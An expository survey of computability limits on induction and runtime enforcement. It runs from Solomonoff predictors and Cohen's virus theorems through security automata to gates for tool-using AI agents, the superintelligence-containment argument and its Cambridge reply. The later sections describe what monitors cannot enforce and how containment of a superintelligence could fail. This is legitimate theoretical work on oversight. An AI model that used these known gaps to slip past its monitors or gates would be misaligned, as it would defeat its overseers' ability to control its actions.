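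Sterkenburg proves that the predictions, unlike the weights, can't even be approximated from below. If they could, a program could output 1s until the approximated probability of another 1 passed ½, then output a 0, and repeat this for ever. Its sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give the wrong bit a probability above ½ infinitely often. A computer can produce estimates that converge to the right prediction, but it can't compute how close the current estimate is.

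Putnam wanted a method that detects every computable pattern and is itself computable. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's predictor doesn't meet both requirements, so it doesn't escape Putnam's argument. Anyone who uses it has to decide when to stop computing and issue a prediction. If a computable rule makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which has a do-the-opposite sequence. Otherwise, the user doesn't have a method. Accepting all predictors that are computable in the limit doesn't help, because Putnam's argument then applies again with the halting oracle added, and the same happens at every higher level.

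Defenders of the theory often call it a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this gives very little guidance, since for any computable predictor one can choose a universal machine and a set of finite limits that make it an approximation to Solomonoff's. The objection seems right about universality, which every computable approximation loses. But the bound on errors still holds for any computable list of candidates, and an overseer can use it to calculate exactly how much a longer list raises the bound.

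### How large a powerful predictor must be

A computable predictor might still learn all the *simple* sequences. Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and finds that a predictor must have a complexity of about n bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

The lower limit follows from the do-the-opposite sequence. Adding a few instructions that flip each guess turns p into q, and these instructions take a fixed number of bits, c. A predictor of complexity k therefore fails on a sequence of complexity at most k + c. If it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then k + c must be greater than n. So no short predictor learns every sequence up to a high complexity, even with unlimited time and data.

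A predictor can still learn some sequences more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by 0s. It makes about half a million mistakes first, but Legg's definition allows that. A predictor needs to be large only if it has to learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity.

For the upper limit, Legg constructs a predictor that contains the number h of programs up to n bits long that produce endless output. To guess bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each output k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the sequence so far and guesses that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, programs that stop producing output can't reach k + 1 bits, so the h programs are exactly those with endless output. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs to count, so writing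 down h takes about n bits, and the predictor has complexity about n plus a small multiple of log n.

Legg then proves that, for large n, no one can identify such a predictor by proof. The argument applies to any consistent system of axioms that can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". A program could search through all proofs in the system until it found a proof of this statement for some p, and then output p. The program needs to contain only the axioms, the search procedure and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of p. But p must have a complexity of about n, so for large enough n the search can never succeed. Legg estimates the limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

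This theorem is consistent with Legg's construction. The construction gives one candidate predictor for each possible value of h. One of these candidates works, but nobody can prove which one.

Legg's lower limit also depends on the requirement that predictors be total. Without it, a predictor can run every program of up to n bits in parallel and copy the next bit from the first one to output the whole sequence so far and one more bit. On any sequence of complexity up to n, this predictor always gets an answer, and each mistake permanently rules out at least one program. It therefore learns to predict all these sequences, yet it needs to contain only the number n and a few fixed instructions. (Freivalds and Zeugmann use a similar method to identify programs.) However, it may wait for ever on other sequences, and an overseer waiting for a prediction can't tell whether one will come.

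### Probabilities for statements about programs

An overseer might want probabilities for more than the next bit, such as the probability that a program will never output a 1. Carnap's inductive logic was meant to provide probabilities for general statements. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine whether a computable system could assign probabilities to every sentence in the language of arithmetic, which can express questions about halting.

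Under the axioms that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982, the sentences of arithmetic with probability 1 are exactly the true ones. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. So no such formula defines the probabilities, and they cannot be computed even with a halting oracle.

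Mercier and colleagues therefore try weaker axioms. Any sentence provable from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, must have probability 1. If Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that either is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Some systems that satisfy these axioms are computable in the limit, but none is computable.

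The proof is by contradiction. If the probabilities were computable, a program could go through all sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either the sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far positive. At least one of the two choices always works, and the program could find one that does by computing the probabilities accurately enough. The accepted sentences would form a computable, consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and in which every sentence about whole numbers can be proved or disproved. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no such theory exists.

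Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities that are computable only in the limit useless in practice, because no finite amount of computation shows how close an estimate is. They suggest looking for systems that don't have to recognise every logical consequence at once. It is still possible to compute probabilities for the next output, for example with a weighted vote over a computable list, but these don't extend to a coherent, computable set of probabilities for everything one can say about a program.

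### Being right most of the time, or about fewer programs

Some predictors can handle many more sequences if they are allowed to keep making mistakes forever, provided that the proportion of wrong guesses shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose a sequence can contain a 1 only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is 0 everywhere else. "Always guess 0" makes at most 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 guesses and at most 1,000 in the first million, even if no program can compute where the 1s fall. But it misses every 1, so its low error rate is not good enough if the 1s are the cases that matter, such as when a 1 means that the program has opened a safe.

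No predictor achieves even the weaker goal on every sequence, because each one is wrong about every bit of its do-the-opposite sequence. Belot also shows that failures remain far more common than successes, in a sense that a game illustrates. Two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add a block of bits. One wants the predictor's proportion of mistakes to shrink to zero, and the other wants to prevent this. The second player can always win by adding do-the-opposite bits on each turn until the sequence has doubled in length, so that at least half of the predictor's guesses so far have been wrong.

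A similar relaxation makes Gold's task possible. Leo Harrington proved that a computable learner can handle every total computable function if it may keep changing its hypothesis forever and each hypothesis may be wrong on finitely many inputs. Fortnow and colleagues give a short proof. The learner imitates Gold's learner, which uses the halting oracle, but it can't consult the oracle. Instead, each of its hypotheses is a program that works out the oracle's answers by simulation, using more steps for larger inputs. On large enough inputs, the simulated answers are right. Harrington's result doesn't conflict with Putnam's argument, because each hypothesis may be wrong about the outputs that come next.

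An overseer can also restrict the class of programs. If the programs must produce each output within a known computable time limit, the predictor can stop any candidate that exceeds it, so it never gets stuck running one. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) uses this to show that a computable predictor can learn every function in any class with a computable time limit. Memory limits also work, because a program with limited memory has only finitely many configurations and must either finish or repeat one.

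Legg gives an example of such a predictor. It is short and learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. The sequences that require a large predictor are therefore extremely slow to compute, and no practical program would produce them. But the short predictor is also very slow. After n bits, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each. After 20 bits, that is up to 4.4 trillion steps for a single guess.

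Putnam's argument applies again when the predictor has a time limit. Legg observes that flipping a guess takes almost no time, so a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite is barely slower than the predictor itself. If a predictor takes one second per guess, some program that takes slightly more than a second per output will make every guess wrong.

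## What a runtime monitor can enforce, from computer security in the 1980s to AI agents

The programs that defeat halting deciders and predictors do the opposite of the prediction. In the 1980s Fred Cohen applied the same construction to virus scanners.

### Viruses and virus scanners

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs. Suppose a scanner D could read any program's text and always tell correctly whether it is a virus. As in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, someone could then write a program that runs D on its own text. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing, and if D answers "not a virus", it infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so no such scanner can exist.

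Recognising new variants of a known virus is no easier. Cohen described a virus that inserts random, harmless statements each time it copies itself, and proved that no procedure can always tell whether two variants of a program behave the same way. In the proof, each variant runs the procedure on the pair. If the procedure classifies them as equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they behave differently. If it classifies them as different, neither prints anything, so they are equivalent.

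As with halting, each case has a method that works. If a virus marks every infected file with 1234567 in the first line, a scanner can refuse to run files that begin with that number. But an attacker who knows about the check can change the mark to 123456. Cohen later published the theory with experiments in *Computer Viruses* (1987), and concluded that defence against viruses was infeasible in large classes of systems.

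Cohen also found a difficulty in detecting viruses by what they do while running. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus, and whether a particular use of it is harmful depends on the source code it is given. Telling harmful uses from legitimate ones therefore requires judging that code, which brings back the original problem. The difficulty comes from the rule being enforced rather than from monitoring at run time. A monitor can easily enforce "no program may write to a file that contains another program", but this would also block compilers.

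### Monitors that can only stop a program

In 2000 Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees one run of a program and can only end that run. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems and hardware work in this way. Three conditions follow from how such a monitor operates:

- It must judge each run separately, because it sees no others. This excludes rules that compare runs, such as "the public output must not depend on the secret input".
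- It can't count on later actions to repair a violation. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor must prevent that trace, because the program might end there.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many actions.

Every rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can't enforce anything else exactly.

Take the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a secret file. Schneider gives a two-state automaton for a rule of this kind. The monitor starts in the state "not read" and looks up each action before the program performs it:

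| Current state | Next action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Not read | Read the secret file | Allow it and switch to "read" |
| Not read | Anything else | Allow it and stay in "not read" |
| Read | Send a message | Stop the program |
| Read | Anything else | Allow it and stay in "read" |

Here is the monitor's state after each action in two traces:

| Step | Trace A | State | Trace B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
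| 1 | Send a message | Not read | Read the secret file | Read |
| 2 | Read the secret file | Read | Write a note | Read |
| 3 | Write a note | Read | Read the secret file | Read |
| 4 | Send a message | Program stopped | Write a note | Read |

The message in step 1 of trace A is harmless, because the program hasn't read the file yet. The monitor blocks the same action in step 4. Trace B may go on forever, and the monitor will never interfere unless the program tries to send something.

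No such automaton exists for "every request is eventually answered". If the monitor stops the program once a request has gone unanswered for 1,000 steps, it cuts off a program that would have answered at step 1,001. If it waits forever, it lets through a program that never answers. Stopping that program would not enforce the property either, because the request would stay unanswered.

A monitor that can't enforce a rule exactly can still guarantee it by enforcing a stricter safety property. Schneider points out that mechanisms for controlling the flow of secret information do this, and that the stricter rule may forbid harmless runs. Safety properties are also easy to combine. If several monitors watch the same program, together they enforce all of their rules.

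### When a finite trace can settle the verdict

Some monitors only report whether a run satisfies a requirement and do not intervene. Researchers in runtime verification, the study of such monitors, ask whether any finite part of a trace can establish that the requirement is satisfied or violated.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi call a finite trace *bad* if every continuation violates the requirement and *good* if every continuation satisfies it. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) also describes "ugly" traces, which no finite continuation can make good or bad. A requirement is usually called *monitorable* if it has no ugly traces, so a verdict always remains possible.

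Every safety property is monitorable, as the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove. If some continuation of a finite trace violates the property, a finite part of that continuation is enough to show it, so a negative verdict is still possible. If no continuation violates the property, the monitor can already give a positive verdict. The same argument with the verdicts swapped shows that co-safety properties, which a finite trace can confirm, are also monitorable. One example is "the program eventually makes a backup". A monitor can report that a backup has happened, but it can't make one happen by stopping the program, so a monitorable requirement is not always enforceable.

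*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives "this action occurs infinitely often" as an example of a property that is neither safety nor co-safety. Every finite trace is ugly for this property, because the action may or may not keep occurring afterwards. Every finite trace is also ugly for "every request is eventually answered", because it can continue in a way that leaves no request unanswered or in a way that includes a new request that is never answered.

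A requirement can also stop being monitorable during a run, as *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains. An example is "the program's first action is to log in, and it then makes backups infinitely often". A monitor can report a violation if the first action is anything else. Once the program has logged in, the monitor cannot determine from any later finite trace whether the requirement holds.

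A monitor can still catch a missing login, so this requirement is still worth monitoring. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses a weaker definition for such cases, under which a requirement is "bad monitorable" if at least one bad finite trace exists. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) shows how to obtain every verdict that finite traces allow. One monitor looks for traces that show the requirement can't be satisfied, and another looks for traces that guarantee it will be. Each task is monitorable even if the original requirement is not.

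### Recognising a violation in time

A violation can occur within a finite trace and still be impossible for a monitor to recognise. Suppose a program must never publish the text of any program that runs forever. This is a safety property, because one such publication breaks the rule irreversibly. But to enforce it, the monitor would have to solve the halting problem each time the program tried to publish something.

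Viswanathan (2000) therefore required that a computer be able to decide, for every finite trace, whether the rule permits it, a condition Schneider had left implicit. This condition makes the limit exact for rules that concern only the trace. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, prove that a monitor that can only stop programs enforces precisely the safety properties that meet Viswanathan's condition and permit a program to do nothing. The last requirement excludes only the rule that forbids every trace. No monitor can enforce that rule, because even the empty trace, left when a program is stopped before it acts, violates it.

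Many of these rules are undecidable for a gatekeeper. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer. Deciding from a program's text whether it obeys this rule is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can enforce the rule by checking the address before each write.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which concerns whether a program would ever break the rule, on any input and after any length of time. Before each action, the monitor only has to decide whether that action would break the rule in the present run. But it can enforce the rule only if it can observe the relevant actions, detect a violation before it is complete, and prevent it.

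Viswanathan also related monitoring to confirmability. If a rule meets the conditions above, the programs that can break it form a confirmable set. One can confirm that a program belongs to the set by running it on more and more inputs for more and more steps and checking every trace. Conversely, if some procedure confirms which programs can break a rule, a monitor with access to the program's text could run this procedure alongside the program, one step per action, and stop the program once the procedure returns yes.

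Hamlen and colleagues noticed that this falls short of enforcement because the procedure may give its answer long after the damage is done. In their example, a service lends a resource to programs and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service may lend it to another program. The rule is that no program may send this signal if it could ever use the resource again.

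A monitor could try to enforce this rule when the program makes the announcement, but it would then have to determine whether any continuation uses the resource. That is as hard as the halting problem, so no computer can do it for every program. The monitor could instead wait until the program tries to use the resource. The violation is then obvious, but another program may already be using the resource. Both checks reject exactly the same programs, so the formal conditions don't distinguish them, although only the check at the announcement would prevent the conflict.

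A monitor's intervention can also break the rule it is meant to enforce. A monitor that can only end programs can't enforce "no program may end" or "every program must save its work before it ends".

### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

To exclude such cases, Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring with *program rewriting*, in which a tool modifies a program before it runs. The rewriter must finish in finite time and produce a program that always obeys the rule. If the original program already obeyed the rule, the new one must be equivalent to it. What counts as equivalent depends on the application. For example, two programs may be equivalent if they produce the same output on every input, even if one is slower.

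A rewriter can build a monitor into a program by inserting a check before each dangerous action. It can also enforce rules that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and programs must behave exactly as they would if the file weren't there. A monitor would have to compare the actual run with the run that would have happened without the file, and it might wait forever for the two to match. A rewriter can change the program so that the file is left out of every directory listing it receives. This makes every program obey the rule without affecting those that would have ignored the file, and the rewriter doesn't have to determine which programs those are.

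Hamlen and colleagues arrive at the following classification:

| Mechanism | Rules it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (a gatekeeper) | Those that are decidable from the program's text | "Stops within 100 steps" |
| Execution monitoring | Those whose violators form a confirmable set and that a rewriter can also enforce | "Never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer" |
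| Program rewriting | All satisfiable rules in the two rows above, and some others | "Behaves as if the secret file did not exist" |

The middle row reflects the correction to Viswanathan's result. For each rule in that row, a monitor can prevent every violation without hindering programs that obey the rule. A monitor can also enforce everything that a gatekeeper can, by performing the same analysis when the program is loaded. Still, a gatekeeper may be better in practice, because a monitor slows the program down, and if it detects a violation halfway through a task, someone may have to undo the completed work.

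Rewriting has limits too. Take the rule that a program must halt on at least one input, and treat two programs as equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. If a rewriter could enforce this rule, one could decide whether any program M halts on at least one input:

1. Write a program M′ that takes a number i and an input x, runs M on x for i steps, and halts if M has halted by then. Otherwise M′ loops forever.
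2. Apply the rewriter to M′. The result must obey the rule, so it halts on some pair of i and x, and a search will find one.
3. Run M on that x for i steps. If M halts, the answer is yes.
4. If M doesn't halt in that time, M′ loops on the pair while the rewritten program halts. The rewriter has therefore changed M′, which it may do only if M′ broke the rule. So M′ never halts, and neither does M.

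No such decision procedure exists, so no rewriter can enforce the rule. Hamlen and colleagues also prove that the set of rules enforceable by rewriting doesn't match any level of the arithmetical hierarchy, logicians' standard scale for grading undecidable questions.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues study *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They can hold actions in a buffer while the program runs as if they were taking effect, then release them once the sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

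For example, suppose a rule says that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This isn't a safety property, because the audit could always still come later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back all the program's actions until it performs the audit, then releasing them together. If the audit never comes, none of the actions take effect, and the rule permits a program to do nothing.

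The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. In every permitted run, the monitor therefore empties its buffer repeatedly, so it eventually releases each action. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties. Edit automata can't enforce any other properties, except in one special case where the monitor can work out the only permitted continuation and perform it itself.

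The monitor still can't enforce "every request is eventually answered" if requests can overlap. Consider a run that makes requests 1 and 2, answers 1, makes request 3, answers 2, makes request 4, and so on. Every request gets an answer, but after the start at least one is always waiting, so the monitor can never safely empty its buffer. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern to show that edit automata can't enforce the rule that a program must eventually release every resource it acquires.

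Holding actions back also works only if the program can continue without their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues give the counterexample of email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the message. Actions that depend on the time are also a problem, since they may have a different effect when the monitor releases them.

### Actions that a monitor can see but not prevent

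Schneider assumes that the monitor can prevent any action by stopping the program. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, drop this assumption and divide actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can't, such as the ticking of a clock.

This affects rules with deadlines. Compare two rules, each with a limit of three time units:

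- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The system must deliver every requested item within three time units.

Both are safety properties. To enforce the login rule, the monitor records each failure, counts clock ticks and refuses logins until enough time has passed. It doesn't need to control the failures or the clock. For the delivery rule, suppose three ticks have passed since a request. The monitor mustn't intervene yet, because the delivery may still arrive in time. If the fourth tick comes before the delivery, it breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. So even when a deadline turns a requirement into a safety property, the monitor may only be able to report a violation.

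Basin and colleagues give the exact conditions under which a monitor can enforce a rule. Every violation must result from an action the monitor can prevent, a computer must be able to decide which finite traces can still lead to a permitted run, and the rule must permit the empty trace.

A computer can check whether a rule meets these conditions if the rule is written as a finite automaton. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. If the rule is written as a pushdown automaton, which adds an unlimited stack, the problem is undecidable. The stack is useful for rules such as "after a failure, undo all previous steps in reverse order".

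The proof uses a rule that permits all infinite traces, the empty trace, and any other finite traces that the pushdown automaton accepts. If the automaton rejects some finite trace, the monitor must prevent it in case the program ends there, but also allow it in case the program continues forever. So a monitor can enforce the rule only if the automaton accepts every non-empty finite trace, and no procedure can decide whether this holds for all pushdown automata.

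### Running the program on other inputs

A monitor that observes a single run can't tell whether a program's public output depends on a secret, because the answer depends on what the program would have done with a different secret. *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) studies mechanisms that can check this without reading the program's code, by running extra copies of it on other inputs.

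To keep the public output independent of the secret inputs, the mechanism runs a second copy of the program that receives only the public inputs. If both copies produce the same public output, the mechanism releases it; otherwise it substitutes one that matches the second copy's. The public output is then always what the program would have produced without the secrets, and a program whose public output already doesn't depend on them is unaffected.

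Corrections have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the rule is that flipping the input bit must flip the output bit, and the program always outputs 0. On input 0, a naive mechanism also runs the program on input 1, gets 0 again, and changes the output to 1. It does the same on input 1, so the corrected program outputs 1 on both inputs and still breaks the rule. Ngo and colleagues solve this by ordering the inputs. The mechanism leaves the output for input 0 alone and compares the output for input 1 with the *corrected* output for input 0.

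Such mechanisms can enforce only *hypersafety* properties, whose violations can always be shown by a finite set of finite observations, possibly from several runs. Ngo and colleagues prove that a mechanism exists for every satisfiable hypersafety property for which a computer can decide which sets of observations make a violation inevitable. Whether a violation is inevitable may be undecidable even when individual violations are easy to spot. For example, suppose a program must output the successive steps of a computation that never ends. If it outputs the first step of a computation that will end, it will inevitably break the rule. To prevent this, the mechanism would have to recognise at the first output that the computation will end.

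Black-box mechanisms can compare runs only because Ngo and colleagues assume that the program is deterministic and answers every input in finite time. Ordinary monitors could not enforce the secret-file rule because a comparison with another run might never finish. The assumption guarantees that every comparison finishes. If a program may get stuck on an input, the mechanism could wait forever for one of its copies to answer.

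### Gates for AI agents that use tools

Many AI agents act through tools that send emails, transfer money or edit files. A *gate* is a monitor that checks each proposed tool call before it takes effect, and then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the theory of monitors to these gates, using an assistant with three rules as an example:

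- Never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to the same recipient in one day.
- Send nothing after the user has withdrawn access.

The main theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to any question of judgement, such as whether a message contains personal information. It does not address whether a filter can supply such answers. Under this assumption, a gate can enforce a satisfiable rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and a computer, given those answers, can decide whether a given finite sequence of actions has already broken it.

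The gate cannot enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Such a rule forbids some endless trace even though every finite beginning of that trace could still continue in a permitted way. At each step the gate has to allow the next action, because the agent may be following a permitted trace, and so it allows the entire forbidden trace. Randomising the gate's decisions doesn't help, because it must still allow each of these actions with probability 1 and therefore allows the whole trace with probability 1.

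Gates are weaker than edit automata because tool calls are often irreversible. For example, a rule might require every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold back each payment until its confirmation arrives, but a gate has to allow or block the payment immediately. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it, and if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. Letting the gate replace actions doesn't allow it to enforce any more rules, although a safe replacement may disrupt the agent's work less than a block.

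Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when nobody intervenes. After the gate blocks the first action, one system proposes no further violations, while the other may propose a new one. Runs without a gate look the same for both systems, so finding out how often a gate would have to intervene requires running the agent with the gate in place.

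### Checking the text of a policy

Before installing a policy, its author may want to check that it can block something, since a rule that can never apply is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no procedure can answer this question for every policy if policies can use two counters, raising and lowering them and testing whether they are zero.

The proof relies on the two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer whose halting problem is undecidable. For any such machine, one can write a policy that stores the machine's two counters and its current instruction. Each time the agent performs an action called "tick", the policy carries out one instruction, and it forbids that tick if the machine reaches its halt instruction. The policy therefore blocks a tick exactly when the machine halts.

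A gate can enforce this policy perfectly, since it deals with one action at a time and only has to update two counters and look up the next instruction at each tick. But there is no general method for finding out whether such a policy will ever block anything, because that question covers every possible sequence of actions.

The question becomes decidable if the policy language is more restricted. In Ray's version, counters can only go up, and a rule can compare a counter, or its value after a proposed increase, only with a fixed number. Counters that belong to different recipients must stay separate. This language can still express spending limits, rate limits, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user has withdrawn access". A daily limit also needs a trusted clock to label each transfer with its date.

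These restrictions reduce the question to finitely many cases. If the spending limit is 100, a checker can treat all totals above 100 as the same, because the total can never decrease. The checker also needs to consider only one recipient, because payments to other recipients don't affect that recipient's total. The number of cases may still be very large, but the checker can search them using memory polynomial in the length of the policy.

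Letting a policy compare two counters can make the question undecidable again. Even if both counters only increase, their difference can rise and fall, so the pair can simulate one counter of a two-counter machine.

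## The halting argument applied to AI, 2016–2024

The monitors and gates described so far check a program's actions one at a time. People who worry about very powerful AI often want a stronger assurance, before anyone switches a system on, that it will do no serious harm. In the preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued from the halting problem that no procedure can give this assurance for a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best human minds. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) published a revised version in a journal under the same title, and the press covered it widely.

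### The containment argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had divided proposals for controlling a superintelligence into those that limit its abilities, for instance by sealing it in a "box", and those that shape its goals. The 2021 version starts from the best case, in which the box works perfectly and experts can test the AI inside it. Could they verify that the AI is harmless before letting it out? The argument that they could not runs as follows:

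1. Treat the AI as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output.
2. Suppose a total program, Harm, could take any R and D and answer correctly whether running R on D will harm humans. Another program, Control, would then run R only if Harm answered no.
3. For any machine T and input I, write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation and, if T halts, performs an action that harms humans.
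4. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. Harm could therefore decide the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.
5. Assume that a superintelligence can simulate any machine, that the world can present it with any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. Then no procedure can solve the containment problem for it.

HaltHarm is the simulate-then-act program from the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm as the final action. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a solution would have to simulate R without letting it affect the world. The proof holds without this assumption, because it rules out every method, including those that only read the code.

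Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program displays superintelligence. This argument requires a definition of superintelligence that depends only on a program's behaviour. Even then, the theorem rules out only a test that is right about every program. It doesn't imply that people would overlook a particular system that kept solving problems nobody else could. Fox (2024) built a separate formal theory of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and concluded that Rice's theorem can't settle in general whether arbitrary machines have them.

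### From every program to one AI

Steps 1 to 4 prove that no gatekeeper can judge correctly, for every program and input, whether harm will follow. Step 5 applies this result to a single AI, which requires more than the AI's ability to simulate any machine. An interpreter that can run every program but has no instruction for opening the safe will never open it, so step 5 also gives the AI a harmful operation. But an AI could have that operation and never use the result of a simulation to decide whether to perform it.

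The halting problem applies again if the AI runs any program it receives, including any harmful operation in it. No procedure can then decide, for every input, whether harm will follow. But showing that such an AI is unsafe doesn't require a general procedure, because the AI would also run a program containing only the harmful operation.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, an article from April 2026, similarly argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. The theorems show only that some programs in an expressive language do.

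Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable if some strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, so a containment strategy has to be exact. A box that blocks every output is sound but not exact, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. They discuss this option separately and object that it gives up the benefits of the AI.

Control also decides before R runs. In the proof, harm is a single explicit operation, so a monitor that recognised this operation could let HaltHarm run and block only the last step, without working out whether T halts. Real harm is much harder to recognise because the effects of an action depend on the world, but the proof doesn't address that difficulty.

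The 2021 version is more cautious than its title. It adds that, in practice, people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. This applies only to a checker that aims to be exact, since a sound one never passes a harmful program. Alfonseca and colleagues also note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are rightly confident that almost nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't determine whether it would.

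### The Cambridge reply

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021. The response accepts the theorem but points out that engineers don't need to judge arbitrary programs. They choose which program to build and reason about that one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

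CSER then challenges the assumption in step 5. The problems that people want an AI to solve are not arbitrary, so a very capable AI could be built without the ability to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate, and nobody concludes from this ability that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

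Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered restricting the programs, but objected that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence, they argued, would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. But a program isn't hard to verify just because its language is Turing-complete. CSER's one-line program can be written in such a language, and engineers have verified an operating-system kernel written in one. The breadth of the input is a more serious obstacle, because a proof about an AI's effects on the world also needs an accurate model of the world.

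CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Pérez-Acle found some evidence for this in 2.2 million randomly generated programs. Those that broke a "never do this" rule almost always did so early, and tests of 128 steps or more caught practically all of them. But he left out programs whose behaviour he couldn't determine, and random programs may not resemble the ones people use.

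Some programs are hard to predict even though nobody designed them to be. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state Turing machines, found by a systematic search through all machines of that size, whose behaviour was still unknown when they wrote. The proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value has since settled all of these cases, which supports CSER's main point that people can solve particular cases without a general method.

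In its reply, CSER describes complex programs with unintended consequences as a great potential source of risk. It doesn't claim that AI will be easy to predict.

### Systems that nobody writes line by line

The strongest answer to CSER is that developers choose a modern AI system less directly than an ordinary program. They choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody has picked individually. CSER's advice to choose a program that one can reason about is difficult to follow when the program is found by this kind of search.

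The architecture still restricts what training can produce. A typical neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always halts, whatever weights training produces. The theorems about arbitrary programs do not apply to a single pass through such a network on inputs of limited size, although checking all those inputs may take far too long.

The class becomes much wider when the system can write and run code, because the engineers choose only the first program and not the ones it then produces. They could forbid this, as CSER suggests, but many people use AI agents because they write and run code. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes the general choice as one between restricting what programs can express and accepting that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it complies with a rule about behaviour.

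A system that rewrites itself raises the same problem over time. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) models self-modification as an update rule, a total program that takes the text of the current version and returns the text of the next. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Safety is a behavioural property.
- The behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the current one.
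- The silent program counts as unsafe, and the update leaves it unsafe.
- The update makes at least one safe program unsafe.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every program whether an update preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. Preserving that status is a behavioural property that the silent program has and the program that becomes unsafe lacks, so Rice's theorem applies.

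Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This conclusion does not follow for every update rule of this kind. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next will be unsafe.

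The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and that the next version, on input 0, returns 0 if the current version halts on input 1 and runs forever otherwise. Someone who knows that the current version is safe may still have to solve the halting problem to determine whether the next one is safe.

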